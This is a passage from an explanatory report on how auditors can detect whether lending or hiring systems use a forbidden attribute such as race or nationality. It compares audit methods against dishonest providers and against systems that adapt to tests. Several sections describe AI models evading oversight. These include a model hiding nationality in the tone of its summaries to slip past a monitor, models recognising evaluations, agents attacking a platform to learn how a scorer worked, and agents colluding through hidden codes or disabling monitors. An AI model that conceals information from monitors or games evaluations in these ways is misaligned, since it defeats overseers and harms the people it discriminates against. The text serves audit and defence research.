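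These figures assume that the firm can change any individual decision. When Verma and colleagues restricted the firm to ordinary models, the gaps it could create were smaller than the bounds. With a simple model of reoffending, the firm could hardly widen the gap once the auditor had inspected more than about 50 people, because changing the model's treatment of one person also changed its treatment of others. But a provider can override a system's output for selected people without retraining it, as Godinot and colleagues observe, and the worst case is then more realistic.

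### Proofs about the model

Cryptographic proofs could commit a firm to using one model. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A lender could publish a fingerprint of its secret model, then prove that the model with that fingerprint produced each answer. Godinot and colleagues describe several such protocols, including one for proving that a developer trained a decision tree fairly and another for certifying fairness on the data a system receives while in use.

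Such proofs let the auditor verify the provider's answers instead of trusting them. But the provider has to take part in the protocol, which may require a lot of computing, and current regulation does not provide for it. If the proofs cover only the answers to the auditor's questions, the provider can still use another model for its customers. To rule that out, its decisions about customers would need proofs as well.

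A provider could instead run the model inside secure hardware, which protects it from tampering. The auditor would then have to trust the manufacturer, and the provider would have to install the equipment.

### Joint audits with dishonest auditors

A single organisation seldom has enough realistic test cases, because medical records and job applications are private. Hospitals, employers and campaign groups could each test the system on their own cases and share only four numbers: how many people they asked about in each of the two groups, and how many in each group received a favourable decision. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions as one audit of all the cases.

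However, nobody can check another participant's counts. Suppose the honest auditors together find that the system approves 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 300 of 1,000 in the other. A dishonest participant reports 400 more people from the second group, all approved. The second group's total becomes 700 of 1,400, or 50%, which equals the first group's rate and hides the 20-point gap.

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, using a language model that identified toxic comments. The true gap between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims was 23 points. Twenty honest auditors could measure it, but adding two dishonest ones made the model appear fair.

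Their remedy divides the audit into rounds, in which each auditor asks a fixed number of questions. Every honest auditor compares each of the others' reports with that auditor's earlier ones and gives less weight to any that change suspiciously. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same collection of cases, so its results stay fairly steady, whereas a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its numbers to cancel out everyone else's. Discarding unusual reports would work less well, because an honest auditor, such as a hospital with unusual patients, can also produce unusual numbers.

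In tests with two language models, this defence reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, a moderately or very unfair model never passed. Models close to the limit were harder to judge because a small error could change the verdict.

Biswas and colleagues assume that each participant has been approved, that the dishonest ones do not coordinate, and that the provider cannot tell the auditors' questions from ordinary traffic. If it could, it might falsify its answers to the honest auditors directly.

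### Genuine answers from a system that uses proxies

At best, these protocols certify that the auditor has seen the system's real answers, but those answers can still rely on proxies. The masking bank described earlier, which chose Black applicants who were unlikely to accept a loan, would pass an audit of approval rates without falsifying anything.

The lender that decides by postcode in the invented town would fail the same audit, but the auditor would need a paired-input test to show that postcode was the cause. In an oblivious audit, the provider would see the pairs in the larger set and could answer both applications in each pair the same way. To find the masking bank's ZIP code check by reading its program, the auditor would need a copy of the program and evidence that the bank uses that same program for its customers.

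## Which tests hold up against a system that adapts

The protocols in the previous section guard against a firm that tampers with its system's answers. If the system itself has adapted to a test, its answers are genuine, so an auditor will find no tampering. But a system can hide its use of the forbidden attribute S only if using S improves its results, it has access to S or to good clues about it, something about the test has shaped its behaviour, and it has the capacity to represent S in a form that the test misses. A test holds up if it removes one of these conditions, or if it measures something that hiding S does not change.

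### What adaptation requires

A system benefits from using the forbidden attribute, S, only if doing so raises the score it is trained to maximize. In the loans that Coots and colleagues studied, adding race and gender hardly improved predictions of default, so a system there would have gained little by using them covertly. However, the permitted data may already have contained proxies that supplied most of what race could add. If so, a test that blocked those proxies would give the system a reason to recover race in another form.

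A system usually has easy access to the forbidden attribute. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five language models favoured women when judging Japanese résumés, even after being told to disregard names and gender. Karvonen and Marks found that a college's name was enough for race to affect a decision.

Training can adapt a system to a test even if the system doesn't recognise the test, as when Elazar and Goldberg's encoder learned to defeat its adversary. A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple detector could use the internal activity of each of six models to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 0.7. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in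 its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the main aim seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a difference of more than 1% in compliance with requests when they were apparently observed compared with when they were not.

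How much hidden information about S an output can carry depends on its form. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit. In free text, a model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and each choice can carry information. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) puts the capacity at several bits per token (a word or part of one). At three bits per token, a 200-token summary could in theory hide 600 bits, while recording which of two groups a person belongs to takes only one.

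### Nationality in the tone of a summary

The loan experiment that Anwar and colleagues later adapted met all four conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran it in *MONA* with a Gemini model, which decided each case from its own summary. A second model rated every summary for hints of nationality, and training subtracted up to one point based on that rating. A correct decision earned one point and a wrong one lost one. As in the later version, nationality always determined the correct decision. Without it, a model could be right at most 70% of the time, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision before any penalty.

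The trained model scored well above 0.4, while its average penalty was below 0.002. In one example, its summary for a Welsh woman described the loan as small compared with her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary emphasized how little money she had left after expenses. Across the data, changing only the nationality greatly reduced the model's score. This paired-input test showed that the model's decisions depended on nationality, which the monitor reading the summaries had missed.

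It is less clear that the monitor caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out of its summaries and conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model tended not to mention nationality before this training, and that this tendency influenced what it learned.

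The researchers also tested a way to remove the benefit of hiding nationality. Their method, MONA, trains each step only on its own reward, so a summary gets no reward for leading to a correct decision later. With the same monitor, the model trained this way scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. But when they rewarded summaries according to the decisions that a separate, fixed model made from them, nationality again affected the summaries' tone. The method can also reduce performance, because the system will not learn strategies whose value appears only in later results.

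### Limits on what the system can see

An overseer can restrict access to S by limiting the inputs. Processing data cannot add information about S, so if D is the decision and X is everything the system sees,

I(D; S) ≤ I(X; S)

This holds for any code, even from a system with full information about the test. The bound does not by itself limit the gap in approval rates, as *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) points out, but a separate proof gives a limit. For two equal groups and a yes-or-no decision, inputs with 0.53 bits of information about S allow a gap of at most 80 percentage points. The lender who decides by postcode in the invented town produces exactly this gap. Even 0.01 bits allow a gap of up to about 12 points. To guarantee a gap below five points, an overseer needs inputs with less than 0.002 bits.

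*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) gives the limit in a form that is easier to use:

largest possible gap = 1 − 2 × (error rate of the best guess of S, averaged over the two groups)

The best guess from the 25 weak clues in the section on inputs is wrong about 15% of the time, so a lender using those clues could produce a gap of up to about 70 points. The formula requires the best possible guess. If the auditor's model predicts S badly, a better model might still predict it well, and the true limit would then be higher than the auditor's estimate. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* also proves that a sample can support a reliable certificate for all future uses of the data only if the data pass on limited detail about each person. Adding random noise is one way to limit that detail. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial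 Inference* (2025) uses a related bound to seek guarantees that hold, with a stated level of confidence, for every later model.

These guarantees depend on the decision-maker using only the filtered data, a premise that *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) states in its proof. A credit-scoring formula with 30 fixed inputs can satisfy this premise, but a language model that retains an earlier conversation with the applicant, searches the web for their name or reads their cover letter cannot, unless the overseer counts all of that information as part of X. The inequality would then still hold, but X might reveal S almost completely.

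Filtering S out of the data also makes predictions worse whenever S and the outcome are linked, even if the original data could predict every outcome perfectly. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) shows that the loss is at least the difference between the groups' outcome rates multiplied by the uncertainty about S. In the invented town, the minimum loss is 0.10 × 1 bit, or 0.1 bits per loan. A lender there starts with 0.61 bits of uncertainty about whether a borrower will default. Even if its data could predict every default, filtering out S would leave at least about a sixth of that uncertainty.

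### Results by group

A gap in approval rates is the same whether the system recovered race from postcodes, the tone of a summary or a private code, so hiding S better does not reduce it. The comparison can cover every real applicant, which leaves no separate test cases for the system to recognise, so the overseer doesn't need to keep it secret. To pass, the system has to change its decisions, which is at least partly what the overseer wants.

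A system that adapts to a test may change its decisions in the wrong way. For example, a bank could mask discrimination by offering loans to Black applicants who are unlikely to accept them. Its decisions alone would contain no information about race, but someone who also knew how keen each applicant was to borrow could work out race from them perfectly. An overseer who counted the loans people took up, as well as the offers, would notice the difference, so using several measures of outcome makes this kind of adaptation harder.

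These tests still miss some harms. Overseers cannot compare groups they have no records of, and the American proposal to end employers' reports on race and sex would leave them with fewer records. Comparing whole groups can also miss a mistreated subgroup. A check of approval rates would miss a lender that approves both groups at the same rate but treats one more harshly years later, when borrowers fall behind.

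Tests that rely on repayment records also miss the people a lender refused. In a simulation in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023), a model had an AUC of 0.795 on the outcomes it could observe but only 0.671 on the whole population. It approved nobody from a group that made up 15% of applicants, but approved 59% of that group when it could learn from everyone's outcomes. Approving some applicants at random raised the whole-population AUC to 0.738 and the group's approval rate to 15%. Comparing approval rates would have exposed the group's exclusion immediately, since the original model approved about 28% of everyone else.

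### Tests that watch for one form of S

Single-feature screens are among the easiest tests to defeat, because a system can spread the same information over several features. Sharma's adjuster openly does something close to this. A screen that predicts S from all the inputs together is much harder to defeat, but it won't find a code that the system creates after receiving the inputs.

Checking a model's stated reasons works no better, because the model can use race without mentioning it in its explanation. Text inspection had the same weakness with the loan summaries, even though the monitor saw everything the model wrote. These tests all cover only some of the places where S could be, so the system can still use S in the others.

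Searching for S inside a model can be more thorough, but Elazar and Goldberg's experiments showed that this requires a new detector that was not used to train the model. Even a new detector finds S only in the forms it can decode.

### Secret tests and fresh tests

A paired-input test shows whether changing S, or a clue to it, changes the decision, regardless of how the system carries that information internally. It works only if the system treats the test cases like real ones. Vohra and Ravikiran's models could usually identify obvious tests of bias when asked. An auditor can make a test harder to recognize by submitting the two applications weeks apart and varying irrelevant details, but each added difference makes a single pair harder to interpret, so the auditor needs more pairs.

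Tests are also hard to keep secret. If a developer sees which cases failed and retrains the system on them, the system may learn to handle those cases without changing how it treats anyone else. Overseers therefore need a supply of tests that developers have never seen, and should tell developers as little as possible about individual results. Withholding those details makes it harder for an honest developer to fix the fault.

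Oblivious audits hide from the provider which answers count. This offers limited help, because a system that has learned to behave well on every case resembling a test will still pass.

### How much can stay hidden

A code that carries more information is usually easier to notice. Suppose a group makes up 20% of applicants, and an honest system mentions hobbies in half of its summaries. Another system could reveal membership perfectly by mentioning hobbies for every member and no one else, but then only 20% of its summaries would mention them. An auditor who flagged any system with six or fewer mentions in 20 summaries would catch this system 91% of the time and wrongly flag an honest one 6% of the time.

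The system could instead mention hobbies for every member and for three eighths of everyone else. Half of all summaries would again mention hobbies, but only 40% of those would be about members. The table also includes a version with a second, unrelated detail that honest summaries also mention half the time.

| Who gets the signal | How often it appears | How often it appears in honest summaries | Information about S |
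|---|---|---|---|
| Members only, one detail | 20% | 50% | 0.72 bits |
| Members and some others, one detail | 50% | 50% | 0.24 bits |
| Members and some others, both details together | 25% | 25% | 0.54 bits |

With one detail, the system has to give up two thirds of the information to look normal. A second detail recovers much of that loss, which is why long, free text is so hard to police. But an auditor who knew each applicant's group could expose all three versions by comparing members' summaries with everyone else's, so labels for S are valuable even when the text looks ordinary. The labels would help much less if the signal varied between applicants according to a secret the auditor didn't have.

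Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, gives the general limit for an auditor who sees only the messages. Let ε be the relative entropy between honest and coded messages, Cachin's measure from an earlier section, but with natural logarithms. Then for any test,

share of codes caught ≤ share of honest systems wrongly flagged + √(ε/2)

If ε is 0.0002 per message, reading one message improves on chance by at most one percentage point. If the messages are independent, their ε values add up, so the limit for 2,500 messages is 50 points. A spy who needs to send one short message can take their time, but a system that passes on every applicant's race leaves evidence in every file, so auditors should pool many cases. Pooling cannot help if ε is zero, as it is in the last two rows of the table.

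Restricting what a system can output leaves less room for a hidden code. If a lender replaced its written summaries with three yes-or-no boxes, each applicant would fall into one of eight categories. Three bits are still more than enough to encode S, but an auditor could compare every category with S directly. The lender would lose any information that did not fit the boxes, such as the reason for a missed payment.

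Rewriting the text keeps more of that information but is less reliable. Anwar and colleagues point out that some codes survive rewriting and that a rewriter may remove legitimate steps from a model's reasoning. An unfavourable tone could also survive if the rewriter treated it as part of the meaning.

### Comparing two readers

Tests that compare readers measure a message's effect rather than its appearance. The steganographic gap, which compares what a receiver and a trusted sentinel gain from a message, depends on how useful the hidden information is, not how much there is. A single bit can therefore produce a large gap if it settles the decision. This makes the gap well suited to detecting the forbidden attribute S, which may take only one bit per applicant to encode.

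The sentinel must be about as capable as the receiver. When Anwar and colleagues used a weaker sentinel on lightly coded text, the sentinel started from a lower level and so gained more than the receiver, which made the gap negative. The auditor also has to ask the right question. The test misses open proxies such as postcode or tone because they produce no gap.

Another comparison can be made without asking a question about hidden content. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) had AI sellers exchange messages in a simulated market, where some pairs had a private code in their wording. Denamganaï reworded the messages without changing their meaning, then measured how much this changed the prices set by the partner and by an outsider, an uninvolved copy of the same model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the partner reacted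 0.59 more than the outsider when there was a code, and the two reacted about equally when there was none. A monitor that read only the sender's messages reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. Another monitor, which read every seller's messages, flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion.

The agents in that study did not know about the test or adapt to it. The test also cannot detect a code carried by meaning, so it would probably miss the tone of the loan summaries.

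*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, August 2026) simulated auctions in which AI bidders could pass one another internal numbers, rather than words, that never appeared in the public record. Some bidders used this channel to keep prices low. A monitor first learned what ordinary private messages looked like, without seeing any examples of collusion. It then flagged unusual messages that also pushed the receiver towards lower bids. The researchers tested for this effect by blocking or replacing a message and observing what the receiver did.

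| Sender and receiver | Average AUC for detecting collusion |
|---|---|
| Same model family | 0.993 |
| Different model families | 0.854 |

Within the same model family, none of the monitor's three parts averaged more than 0.82 on its own, so most of the monitor's success came from combining them. In auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, its AUC was at least 0.917.

These rates probably overstate how well the monitor would do against a system that adapts. The researchers supplied a single code, which never changed in response to the monitor, and told the receivers that a private message was coming. The main figures also count collusion in open text as a success, so they don't show how well the monitor detects only hidden messages. All four models were small by current standards, and with one of them the hidden messages hardly affected the auction's revenue. The monitor also needs access to the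 models' internals and a matching case in which the message was harmless or blocked. A company auditing its own agents might have both, but an outside regulator usually would not.

### Is adaptive concealment a present concern?

A sceptic can point out that the documented harms in lending and hiring come from ordinary correlations, biased records and badly designed rules. A model that isn't given the forbidden attribute can still learn from postcodes without using a hidden code. Current models are also poor at concealment, and covert reasoning seldom succeeded in Karpov's tests. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on readable reasoning for hard tasks, which makes monitoring that reasoning likely to work. Even the loan experiment, the closest evidence for concealment of a forbidden attribute, used artificial data in which nationality was unrealistically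 useful, and its result barely depended on the monitor's penalty.

Much of this is right, but poor covert reasoning is only partly reassuring, because a system can discriminate without solving a problem in secret. It only has to encode one fact about each applicant, and training can produce that without any skill at deception, as the map translators showed. Skill is also becoming less of an obstacle. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin and Marshall (2026) conclude that the main barrier for leading agents with tools is now agreeing on a scheme rather than knowing how to build one. This barrier matters less inside a single lender's system, where training can shape the sender and receiver together. METR also found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that agents could disable or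 fool them.

The evidence does not show that any lender or employer now runs a system that hides race in a private code. For most of them, the urgent task is still to measure outcomes and look for ordinary proxies. Concealment is a realistic concern when a developer trains a system against a detector of the forbidden attribute, especially if the attribute helps the system do its task and the system writes free text. Developers can reduce that risk now by keeping their best tests out of training.

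### The tests compared

The table assumes that the auditor has reliable records of S for every test that needs them. An ordinary learner picks up correlations without adapting to the test. A dishonest provider may falsify answers or withhold information. An adaptive system gives genuine answers, but training or its own reasoning has fitted them to the test.

| Test | Ordinary learner | Dishonest provider | Adaptive system |
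|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on everything the system sees | Caps the possible gap | Works only if someone verifies the inputs | Holds unless memory, tools or free text bring S back |
| Results by group | Shows a gap but not its cause | Works with independent records; fails on answers the provider can change | Holds for the groups and results it covers; misses delayed harm and unchecked subgroups |
| Single-feature screen | Finds strong proxies but misses combinations | Weak, since the provider can split or omit features | Weak, since S can move to other features |
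| Prediction of S from all inputs | Shows what the inputs reveal, not what the system uses | Needs a complete list of inputs | Still measures the inputs, but misses codes created later |
| Paired inputs | Shows whether the changed facts affect the decision | Fails if the provider recognises the pairs | Works if the system treats the pairs like real cases |
| Search for S inside the model | Finds the forms of S that the detector can read | Needs proof that customers get the same model | Needs a new detector that played no part in training |
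| Stated reasons and text inspection | Often miss S | Weak, since the provider can edit the text | Weak, since S can pass through tone or a code |
| Comparison with a sentinel | Finds no gap for open proxies | Needs the real messages and the real receiver | Works with a comparable sentinel and the right question |
| Rewriting of messages | Leaves open proxies in place | Works only if the overseer controls the channel | Disrupts codes in wording but not in meaning |
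| Secret check questions | Find nothing, since the answers are genuine | Catch frequent falsification but often miss a few false answers | Find nothing, since the answers are genuine |
| Documents that show intent | Usually show only a search for accuracy | Strong evidence if someone obtains them | May show how developers trained the system, but not what it learned |
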